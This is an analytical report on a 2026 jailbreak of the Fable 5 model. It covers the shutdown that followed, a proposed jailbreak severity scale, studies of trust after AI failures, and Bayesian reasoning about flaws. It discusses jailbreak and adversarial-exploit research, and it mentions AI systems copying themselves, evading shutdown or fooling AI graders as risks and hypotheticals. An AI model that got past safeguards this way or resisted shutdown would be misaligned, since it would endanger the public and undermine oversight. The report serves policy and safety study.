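Amodei and the officials had spent Friday arguing about whether the jailbreak was serious, with no agreed way to decide. Anthropic then began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early version and asked for criticism. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

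| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | other available tools can do the same | it produces expert-level work or speeds up experts a lot |
| Breadth | how many different tasks and targets it works on | it works on a single vulnerability | it works on many targets and kinds of attack |
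| Ease of weaponization | how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | it needs skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can learn the technique | finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | it is already public |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. People can raise the level if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

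Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and put a huge number of systems at risk. If someone had jailbroken a model just before then and got it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same behavior from a jailbroken model today would give an attacker no added capability, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it.

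This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, and it avoids treating every unwanted answer as a disaster. It also favors Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If every other model tested could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero, and the jailbreak that led to two models being taken offline would rank at the bottom of the scale. Anthropic was the scale's main author, had just lost its best products for more than two weeks over that jailbreak, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amazon, which found the jailbreak, has billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. These interests don't make the scale wrong, but they are a good reason for people without a stake in the companies to test it on cases where its ratings would go against the companies' interests.

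More fundamentally, the scale mostly rates a jailbreak by what it has already done. Officials feared what the Amazon technique might do with harder code, and they could not have judged that from a score of zero based on easy code. The rule that lets people raise a score helps only if somebody suspects that the first tests were too easy. A better procedure would require testers to try a new jailbreak on the hardest tasks the model can do before scoring it.

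The scale can also understate the danger from the industry as a whole. Suppose five companies release models that can all write the same serious exploit, and all five have weak safeguards. An attacker who jailbreaks any one of them gains nothing that the other four don't offer, so each jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, even though the public is in more danger than before the releases. Comparing a model with its competitors is right for deciding whether to recall it, but decisions about what the whole industry may release should be based on a comparison with a world in which none of these models is available.

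It also matters who does the scoring. Whether a jailbreak "significantly" speeds up an expert is a matter of judgment, and the developer usually knows the most about the jailbreak and has the most to lose from a high score. Anthropic promised to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so that they could run their own tests before release. It also promised to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a common industry standard. Early access alone wouldn't have prevented the June dispute. The government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and didn't object. But the company and the government hadn't agreed on which test result would be bad enough to stop a release.

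### Congress, allies and the next jailbreak

While the models were offline, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked twelve questions, including whether the worrying capability was unique to one model, whether other public models had it, and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard. If it had not, officials had no sound basis for thinking that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals.

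In the letter, the members also questioned the order's legal basis. They understood that the department had relied on a rule about military intelligence uses of exported goods, and they asked what facts showed such a risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress hadn't written the powers behind it with publicly available AI services in mind.

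Politicians in other countries drew lessons about depending on foreign AI more than about jailbreaks. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI was now as essential as electricity, and that whoever controls it can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticized his own country for putting safety rules ahead of building AI. The shutdown was good evidence for Philippe's point whether or not the jailbreak was serious. A trivial jailbreak would strengthen his point, since it would mean that allies could lose access over a minor problem.

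The order may also have made people less willing to report flaws. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Outside researchers who use the model have a similar reason to stay quiet, because reporting a flaw to get it fixed could make them and millions of other people lose access. The scale gives a lower score to jailbreaks that a trusted reporter keeps secret, so researchers have some reason to tell the developer first. Anthropic also opened a program where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review.

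Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported on July 4 that the security researcher Vitto Rivabella had already announced a new jailbreak on X, though it described the story as online rumors. This time Fable 5 stayed available, and FAR.AI's tests in mid-July found no universal jailbreak.

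## How the public and forecasters revise their beliefs after AI fails

Verasight's June 2026 poll couldn't show whether the Fable 5 jailbreak had changed respondents' beliefs, because nobody had surveyed them before it happened. Experiments can measure how an AI failure changes beliefs by showing it to some people and not to others. Most experiments so far measure whether people still want to use a system after it fails, and few measure whether they fear it more.

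### Giving up on a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the largest, 1,036 people recruited online estimated the ranks of US states, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. Participants and the model had the same few facts about each state, such as its population rank and number of major airports.

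One group first made ten practice forecasts and saw the right answers. A second group saw ten of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecast or the model's forecast for one more state. A perfect forecast paid $1, and each rank of error reduced the bonus by 15 cents.

The model's forecasts were off by 4.3 ranks on average and people's by 8.3, so people would have earned an average of 49 cents by using the model, compared with 30 cents by using their own forecasts. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the same data, reports how many people in each group chose the model.

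| What people saw before choosing | People | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 267 | 54% |
| their own results | 261 | 60% |
| the model's results | 253 | 44% |
| both | 255 | 42% |

Seeing the model's results reduced the share of people who chose it over their own judgment from 57 to 43 percent. People didn't become significantly less likely to rely on their own judgment after seeing their own errors, which were much larger than the model's.

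The other studies found the same pattern. In one, 361 people in a university laboratory predicted how well business students had done. In another, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, so pride in their own judgment can't fully explain the pattern. Across all five studies, 741 people saw the results of both the model and the human forecaster, and 83 percent of them saw the model do better. In the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its results, although in one study the difference could have been due to chance.

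It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model. People who heard that "thoughtful analysts" built it may have expected nearly perfect forecasts, then learned that it was usually about four ranks off. In the airline study, average confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.34 on a five-point scale among people who saw only its results. Those people had even less confidence in their own forecasts, averaging 2.83, but most of them still chose their own forecasts over the model's.

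People who had seen both the model's results and their own chose the model least often. Unlike those who had seen only the model's results, they had feedback on their own accuracy, so they had all the information they needed to choose correctly. They seem to have compared the model with perfection when they should have compared it with their own performance.

The reanalysis confirms the calculations but isn't a new test, because it uses the original data. Dietvorst and colleagues had run the airline study to replicate a smaller version with 410 people, after similar studies had given weaker results. Other researchers have also found that after bad advice, people reduce their reliance on an algorithm more than on a person. A 2021 experiment found an exception when the algorithm could learn from its mistakes.

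All of these errors were ordinary mistakes on the kind of case the model was built for, so they were direct evidence of its typical performance. A Go player who stopped reviewing games with KataGo because of the ring exploit would be making a bigger mistake than the people in these studies, since the exploit isn't direct evidence of how KataGo typically plays.

### When people forgive the machine

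People don't always judge algorithms more harshly than humans. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) suggest in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* that people partly react to whichever option is unusual. They told 594 people about a college that tested its admissions process on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The process missed 16 of the 30. Some participants read that an admissions officer had made these errors, and others read that an algorithm had.

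The researchers also varied which method they described as normal, telling participants that the college had used it for ten years, that 85 percent of the field used it, and that the system depended on it. Participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how serious the errors were and how concerned they were about continued use of the method that made them. The researchers averaged the two ratings.

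When officers were the norm, people rated the algorithm's errors 5.01 and the officer's 4.23 (higher is harsher), a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. When algorithms were the norm, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, a gap of about 0.3. The gap narrowed mostly because people rated the human officer more harshly, while their ratings of the algorithm hardly softened. When people recommended which method to use in future, making algorithms the norm could even turn the bias against humans.

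This may help explain why Go players kept using KataGo, which they had relied on for years before anyone exploited the ring flaw. It would also imply that language models will lose fewer users after failures as they become the normal way to do more jobs. But the experiment used a made-up college and a description of what was normal, which is very different from relying on a program for years.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found that people evaluating answers to economic questions didn't systematically favor those from humans over those from algorithms. This is consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants were also fairly willing to use a model until they saw it make mistakes.

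People can also be more lenient toward machines when assigning blame. Earlier experiments found that people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and reacted more mildly to a company's scandal when an algorithm had caused it. Someone can blame an algorithm less for an error and still not want to use it again.

### From one system to all of them

News of an AI failure is usually about a system the reader has never used, so it may mainly affect what the reader thinks of other systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung tested this in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), which reports 13 studies with 3,724 people in total. In the first, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had.

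They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that an algorithm (or a person) doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The difference was nearly the same among 300 people chosen to represent the US population, who read about social security payments, and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology, who read about fraud detection.

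In a further study, 502 participants rated algorithms as almost a full standard deviation more alike than people who do the same work. This difference statistically accounted for about 70 percent of the effect. Participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalized as much as those who scored badly. In another study, the effect disappeared when the researchers told participants that the algorithms doing this work had little in common.

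The first three studies lacked a control group that rated the Kentucky system without first reading about a failure. Some participants may already have believed that algorithms make more mistakes than officials do, and the news story may not have changed their view. In the later study, the researchers tried to address this by telling everyone that 35 to 40 percent of such calculations were wrong. But that figure covered the whole program, so participants could still assume that algorithms were responsible for more than their share of the errors. The effect disappeared when algorithms seemed varied, which is better evidence that people were generalizing.

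Whether people are right to generalize from one AI system's failure to others depends on how similar the systems are. Longoni and colleagues point out that different contractors and agencies build the government's systems, so an error in one state's system is weak evidence about another's. By contrast, someone who inferred from KataGo's losses that other top Go programs would also misjudge rings would have been right. With jailbreaks, assuming that other models share a flaw is right for some and wrong for others, as the gap between Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in FAR.AI's tests showed.

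### From one answer to the next

People also have to guess what a model can do from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using questions from 79 tests of language models. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

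For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They usually saw no connection between, for example, a question about a television comedy and one about arithmetic. When they did see a connection, wrong answers mattered more than right ones. A program that Vafa and colleagues trained on the responses predicted a change of belief 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

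This asymmetry could be sensible. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be good, answering 95 percent of questions correctly, or mediocre, answering 60 percent correctly. After one right answer, the chance that it is good should rise from 50 to 61 percent. After one wrong answer, it should fall from 50 to 11 percent. People who expect a system to succeed learn more from a failure than from a success, so a strong reaction to a failure isn't necessarily an overreaction.

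The more surprising result came from comparing the trained program's predictions of what people would believe with what eight language models could actually do. The researchers scored the match in several ways, varying how heavily they counted trusting a wrong answer. When this counted no more than doubting a right one, people's predicted beliefs fitted GPT-4 best. When it counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 came last, slightly behind much smaller and weaker models (0.379 compared with 0.392 for the best).

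GPT-4 answered more questions correctly than the others, but its successes led people to trust it on questions it would get wrong. Similarly, after Llama-2 solved a problem about income and savings, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong. The gaps between models on the strictest score were small, and all of these models are now old. But people can easily make the same mistake with stronger systems. Before 2022, many people assumed that a program able to beat every professional at Go must be able to detect when a group of stones is in danger.

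### Judging AI by what people find hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people make these guesses because they assume that whatever is hard for a person is also hard for an AI system. If so, they would see a failure on an easy task as a sign of very low ability, since a person who can't do easy problems can't do hard ones either.

Researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and to people. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and the average person 67 percent. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. Of these participants, 222 predicted a random person's answers and 911 predicted ChatGPT's.

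Participants relied on how hard problems are for humans when predicting how both a person and ChatGPT would perform. This difficulty affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as strongly as their predictions for a person, though it shouldn't have affected the ChatGPT predictions at all. Participants also lowered their expectations of ChatGPT more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard one than after it solved an easy one.

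A second experiment tested whether experience corrects this. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI and saw the result each time. They then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind.

The best choice was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, for an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving the AI every problem would average 13.2. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of 59 participants gave it every problem, compared with 15 percent of 58 when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". The groups were small, but the result suggests that making an AI seem human encourages people to predict its performance as they would a person's.

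Dreyfuss and Raux then tested the idea outside the laboratory with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but half the parents saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and the others saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person might mistakenly explain where to install one, but would be less likely to give advice on baby food.

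After the chatbot, Dewey, made more human mistakes, 49 percent of parents chose a link to it over a link to articles, compared with 39 percent after it made strange ones. The proportional difference in later use was larger (3.3 percent compared with 1.3), but those percentages represent about 15 and 6 parents. Dewey answered most questions well, so parents who gave up on it after a strange answer probably lost a useful tool.

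KataGo's failure to save its ring is a clear case of a strong system failing at something easy. Dreyfuss and Raux's results therefore suggest that people will lower their opinion of KataGo's overall play more than the exploit justifies.

### An experiment that found less than expected

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found little support for their expectation that people rely less on an AI after it fails at easy tasks than after it fails at hard ones. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated.

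Participants then offered money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average offer was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People offered 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect. The estimated difference was about one cent, give or take two or three, and two extra failures lowered offers by only two or three cents. On a separate questionnaire, easy failures did significantly more to lower participants' expectations of how useful AI would be. There was also weak evidence of an effect on offers among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps the others had already heard that AI systems fail at odd things, so an easy failure no longer surprised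 them.

Anthis and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people don't mind strange failures as long as they can see the pattern. People trust a calculator even though it can't hold a conversation. In this experiment, the failures were all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complicated ones, so the pattern was fairly easy to spot. Dewey's mistakes had no obvious pattern, and someone who hadn't heard about rings wouldn't see one in KataGo's losses either.

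The offers are also evidence against the idea that people always overreact to AI errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would value a try at 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five in ten, a drop of 20 cents. The actual offers dropped by 6 cents. Participants may have doubted their own ability to describe a diagram, which would lower every offer and make the tool's record matter less. Even so, they reacted much less than the failure rate alone would suggest, whereas many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned a model that was clearly better than they were.

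The two experiments measured belief differently, which may be part of the reason. In the airline study, people had to choose between the model and themselves, so a slight loss of confidence could reverse a close decision. The other experiment used offers of money, which can fall by just a cent or two. News reports about AI tend to force an either-or choice like the one in the airline study, because they present a system as superhuman or not, or as safe or not.

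### Less trust is different from more fear

In the airline study, participants risked losing only a bonus of up to a dollar. Those who stopped using the model had decided it wasn't good enough, and nothing suggests that they were afraid of it. The parents who turned away from Dewey also had a simple alternative.

Trust and fear are harder to separate when people can't avoid the system. People who apply for disability benefits can't choose whether an algorithm calculates them, so if they expect more errors, they also expect more harm to themselves. Longoni and colleagues warn that algorithmic failures can make people less willing to apply for public services. Tariq and colleagues come closest to measuring perceived risk, because they asked how concerned people were about continued use. But they combined that answer with a rating of how serious the errors were, and both questions were about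 a system that did its job badly.

None of these experiments showed participants a jailbreak, in which a safeguard fails but the model's skill is unaffected. None measured whether a failure made participants more worried about deliberate misuse or about AI systems escaping human control. Their results are therefore no basis for predicting how the public reacts to news like the shutdown of Fable 5.

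A simple experiment could test whether people distinguish a failure of skill from a failure of a safeguard. Researchers could show one group a jailbroken model giving correct instructions for a cyberattack, another a jailbroken model giving useless ones, and a third an ordinary refusal. They would then ask participants separately how capable the model is, how much harm criminals could do with it, and whether they would use it at work. If people understand the distinction, the correct instructions should raise their estimate of harm without lowering their estimate of capability.

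### What forecasts could show

Forecasts are another way to measure belief, because forecasters on sites such as Metaculus and Manifold have to give a number and can change it as news arrives, until the question closes. Suppose one question had asked whether anyone would publish a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by August 2026, and another whether an AI-assisted cyberattack would cause a billion dollars of damage by the end of the year. If the first forecast had risen sharply after the Amazon report and the second had not changed, forecasters would have taken the report as evidence that the safeguards were weaker, but not that such an attack was more likely.

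The cause of a jump in a forecast can be unclear. The public learned about the Amazon report and the government's shutdown order on the same night, so a forecast might have moved because of either one. Pelrine's wins over KataGo made the news in a week when chatbots were also making wild errors. A change in a forecast also doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A review by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that Metaculus forecasts in a tournament about AI progress had only narrowly beaten chance.

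The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more direct attempt to learn what would change people's minds. The institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably permanent) by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly generalists with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12 percent.

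Participants searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One crux was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The two groups' beliefs barely converged during the project, and they expected even one of the best cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point.

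That crux concerns a dangerous ability, which is much more directly relevant to the risk than a lost game of Go. If learning about it would hardly change either group's beliefs, a flaw in a Go program would probably change them even less. The disagreement is also partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within a thousand years.

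The Forecasting Research Institute's project can't show how forecasters reacted to KataGo's defeats. According to the institute, the project ran in April and May 2023, two months after Pelrine's wins, and followed a larger tournament held in the summer of 2022, before the first attack on KataGo. Comparing the project's forecasts with the tournament's wouldn't help much, because the institute chose the project's 22 participants because they disagreed, and ChatGPT came out between the two.

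### Capability ahead of forecasts, robustness behind

These projects didn't compare forecasts from before and after a flaw was discovered, but they can still show whether people tend to overestimate AI's capabilities or its resistance to attack. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organized a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores AI systems would achieve on four tests by the middle of 2022.

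| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognizing images that an attacker has altered) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The last test measures worst-case performance. An attacker makes tiny changes to each picture to make the program mislabel it, for example by labeling a cat as a truck. The score is the share of pictures the program still labels correctly. This was the only test on which AI did worse than forecasters had expected.

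This fits Gleave's conclusion from Go that robustness improves less than people expect as systems become more capable. But this is one test over one year, and the result fell short of the forecast by less than four points, while the error on MATH was ten times as large. Since then, robustness has also improved more than people expected. By July 2026, common jailbreaks no longer worked on the best-protected language models. The contest is good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics, but only weak evidence that they overestimated progress in robustness.

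More recent forecasts have again underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

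His own forecasts were also too low. He expected AI systems to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

Some people did expect too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, in which AI progress speeds up dramatically during 2027. On the measures they could quantify, progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, which they revised in July to about 75 percent. Their scenario predicted much faster progress than most forecasts did, so this result is compatible with Todd's finding that most people's forecasts were too slow.

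During the same 18 months, testers kept breaking the safeguards of leading models, and the exploit against KataGo still had no complete fix. Anyone who took those failures as a sign that AI progress was about to stall was wrong. But Todd's count doesn't show that many people reasoned this way. Superforecasters' estimates may have been too low because they expect most trends to slow down, and they might have given the same numbers if nobody had ever beaten KataGo.

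Underestimating AI progress also does not make someone wrong about the danger. A forecaster could predict mathematics scores that are far too low and still be right that a catastrophe is very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the connection between the two kinds of error as an open question. As the questions in its 2022 tournament come due in 2030, the institute plans to check whether the people who best predicted those eight years also hold different views about the long-term risks.

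## Does a flaw justify lowering estimates of capability or danger?

Experiments can show how people change their minds after an AI system fails, but not whether they are right to. People who drew strong conclusions from KataGo's defeats or from jailbreaks mostly relied on one of four general arguments. Two of these make AI seem less frightening after someone finds a flaw, and one makes it seem more frightening. According to the fourth, most flaws reveal little that is new.

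### "It was never really skilled"

Some people think that flaws like KataGo's show that AI systems only imitate skill, so fears about them are inflated. In the discussion of the article by Gleave and colleagues, one reader explained what imitation might mean in Go. When two groups race to capture each other, a player can use a general rule to tell that a group with 23 liberties will beat one with 22, without looking 23 moves ahead. The reader had assumed that strong programs had learned such rules too, but now suspected that they were "just good at faking it, most of the time".

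This matters for danger because the worst scenarios involve situations that no system has met in training. An AI system trying to escape human control would face people opposing it in ways it had never seen, and it would probably fail if its skills only worked in familiar cases. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) mostly argues the other way, but it considers the possibility that current systems offer only a "facsimile of intelligence", that AI able to transform the economy is still decades away, and that many of the flaws will disappear once systems are truly intelligent.

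Shallow skill still works in the cases it covers. KataGo beats every professional at ordinary Go, whether or not it has learned the general concept of a liberty. Similarly, a model could break into a company's network without a deep understanding of computers, because most companies run ordinary software of the kind it trained on. People can also fail badly outside familiar conditions. The FAR.AI essay gives the example of cult members who lost their possessions, their freedom and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among others who might deceive them.

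Progress has also been faster so far than most forecasters expected, which counts against the prediction that it would be slow. The argument gives good reason to doubt that a system will perform well in conditions it has never encountered, but little reason to doubt its abilities in familiar ones.

### "The gaps are what make it dangerous"

People supervise a system that fails often, but once a system has won thousands of games, they trust it, stop checking its work and put it in charge of more. Its rare failures then do more damage. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) argues that AI systems in high-stakes settings must therefore withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. It also points out that a disaster like Chernobyl can make people too uneasy to use a technology that would have benefited them.

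The FAR.AI essay argues that this gap between typical and worst-case performance will probably last. Its best evidence comes from programs that recognize images. In early 2023, the best of them labeled 91 percent of a standard set of photographs correctly. A leading program designed to resist tampering labeled only 84 percent correctly on the same kind of photographs, which unprotected programs had matched four years earlier. It was guaranteed to label 77.8 percent correctly if an attacker made extremely small changes to the pictures, and 54.6 percent if the changes were three times as large but still invisible to people. The last figure is lower than the 62 percent that a famous program from 2012 scored on untouched photographs.

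FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the economy, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it later, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. These are guesses, but the standard was lenient, since "solved" meant only that nobody could exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

The danger also depends on how people use the flawed system. FAR.AI was most worried about AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems, and it rated several such arrangements. Rewarding a system for high marks from an AI grader came out as high risk. Training a system to copy human examples came out as low to medium risk, because it gains nothing by fooling anyone. (It also can't become much better than the people it copies.)

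The main objection is that this danger comes from misplaced trust, and discovering a flaw reduces trust. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, quoted by the University of Edinburgh, expected known flaws to limit how widely people could deploy AI models "if it's trivial to make them do bad things". On that view, the danger lies in undiscovered flaws. The objection is partly right, but people don't always become more careful after hearing about a flaw. In *Exploitable by Default*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave observed that people were giving general AI systems "access to more and more things".

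### "All complex systems have flaws"

Banks rely on software even though every large program has bugs. Security specialists therefore tend to ask how much damage a flaw could do, how likely an attack is and what a fix would cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may have no immediate need for models that can resist attack. An earlier version of their paper, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), explains that attacks are often unlikely, that protecting the model is expensive and makes it less accurate, and that better fixes often exist outside the model.

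For example, a shop that uses a model to approve refunds could limit automatic refunds to $50 and have an employee check larger ones. Anyone who fooled the model would then get at most $50 per refund. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2023), a policy research group, similarly recommended that organizations extend their existing cybersecurity procedures to cover flaws in AI and share information about attacks.

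Anthropic reasoned this way about Fable 5 when it said it expected people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones. But in a footnote to the same post, it acknowledged that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but nobody can point to the part of a language model that lets a certain wording get past its safeguards. The comparison with ordinary software therefore makes jailbreaks seem easier to fix than they are. The refund example also works only because the shop can limit its loss, and nobody can put a similar limit on the harm from instructions for a weapon. Raff and colleagues accept that some organizations should worry about attacks on their models.

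If people call every flaw expected after the fact, no discovery can ever count against a system. They can avoid this by saying in advance what would surprise them. One reader of Gleave and colleagues' article doubted that someone who thought new training would fix KataGo would bet at 1,000 to 1 that another 50 years of research would find no new weakness. The reader also thought that many people in 2015 would have predicted that such attacks would fail against vastly superhuman Go programs. Anyone who had predicted that would have learned something from KataGo's defeat.

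### "We could use the flaws ourselves"

If an AI system ever turned against people, a flaw like KataGo's might help them stop it. This would be most likely during Yudkowsky's "Kasparov Window", the period when people can still learn to exploit a partly superhuman machine. An amateur can give KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win, which seems to support this hope.

Pelrine's win depended on months of computing against an unchanging copy of KataGo, and people might not get such a copy of a hostile system in time. People would also have to realize they were in a fight. Yudkowsky drew this lesson from AlphaGo's early wins, in which professionals often thought the position was even until the program had won. He also thought a superhuman system with bugs was likely only if AI systems did little or nothing to improve themselves.

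Flaws also help people who attack a well-intentioned AI system. In a hypothetical case from the FAR.AI essay, a capable system is aligned with people's interests, but a hostile government tricks it into acting against them. Attackers have an advantage in exploiting a system if they have a copy of it and plenty of time.

The most practical way to use flaws as a safeguard would be for a developer to search its own models for exploits before release and keep a few secret for emergencies. But a criminal might find the same exploits, so the developer would also have a strong reason to repair them. This possibility justifies a little less fear of a system that its developer has studied closely, but almost no reduction in fear of a system that someone else controls or that can retrain itself.

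### How far one finding should move a belief

Part of the disagreement arises because the four arguments concern different beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a finding should change each one. It is easiest to use with odds. To compare two claims, A and B:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the finding if A is true ÷ chance of the finding if B is true)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the finding was about equally likely under either hypothesis, so it should hardly change anyone's mind, however dramatic it looks. The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative.

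Suppose that in 2022 someone thought it equally likely that KataGo's skill held everywhere and that it had gaps an opponent could use. They thought a determined search had a 90 percent chance of finding an exploit if there were gaps, and a 10 percent chance if there weren't, to allow for some trick with the rules. Once a search found an exploit, the odds in favor of gaps went from 1:1 to 9:1, so they should now be 90 percent confident that KataGo has gaps.

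By contrast, finding an exploit should only slightly lower confidence that KataGo beats professionals in ordinary games. Someone who knew its record might have been 99 percent sure of that, which is odds of 99 to 1. On the assumptions above, a search had a 50 percent chance of finding an exploit in a program that beats professionals. A program weaker than professionals would probably have more gaps, so suppose the search's chance was 60 percent in that case. The new odds are 99 × 50/60, or 82.5 to 1, and confidence falls to 98.8 percent. The calculation supports Wu's distinction in Scientific American between average and worst cases.

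Marcus and Gleave could both accept these numbers and still disagree about danger, because the calculation doesn't measure how much harm a gap would cause.

Suppose someone thinks a new model is equally likely to have strong or weak safeguards, and that testers find at least one jailbreak 90 percent of the time if the safeguards are strong and 100 percent of the time if they are weak. The likelihood ratio is 100/90, or about 1.1, so finding a jailbreak raises the chance of weak safeguards from 50 percent to about 53 percent. News that someone has jailbroken a new model is therefore almost no evidence about how good its safeguards are.

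A universal jailbreak can be much stronger evidence if the search was limited. Suppose a tester with $300 to spend has an 80 percent chance of finding one if the safeguards are weak and a 10 percent chance if they are strong. If the safeguards were initially judged 50 percent likely to be weak, success raises that estimate to 89 percent and failure lowers it to 18 percent. FAR.AI ran similar tests in July 2026, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between models, so learning that one exists is far less informative without knowing the cost.

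### How hard people searched

How much a discovered flaw should change an estimate depends on how much effort it took to find. Suppose a system's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and each jailbreak attempt has a 3 percent chance of working against strong safeguards and a 30 percent chance against weak ones. If the first attempt works, the probability that the safeguards are weak rises from 50 to 91 percent. If 100 people each make one independent attempt and at least one succeeds, the probability rises only to 51 percent, because at least one attempt would succeed 95 percent of the time even against strong safeguards.

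Even a universal jailbreak is weak evidence if it was found with enough skilled effort, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in every system it tested. The effort needed to find one is more informative, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares that effort for two models.

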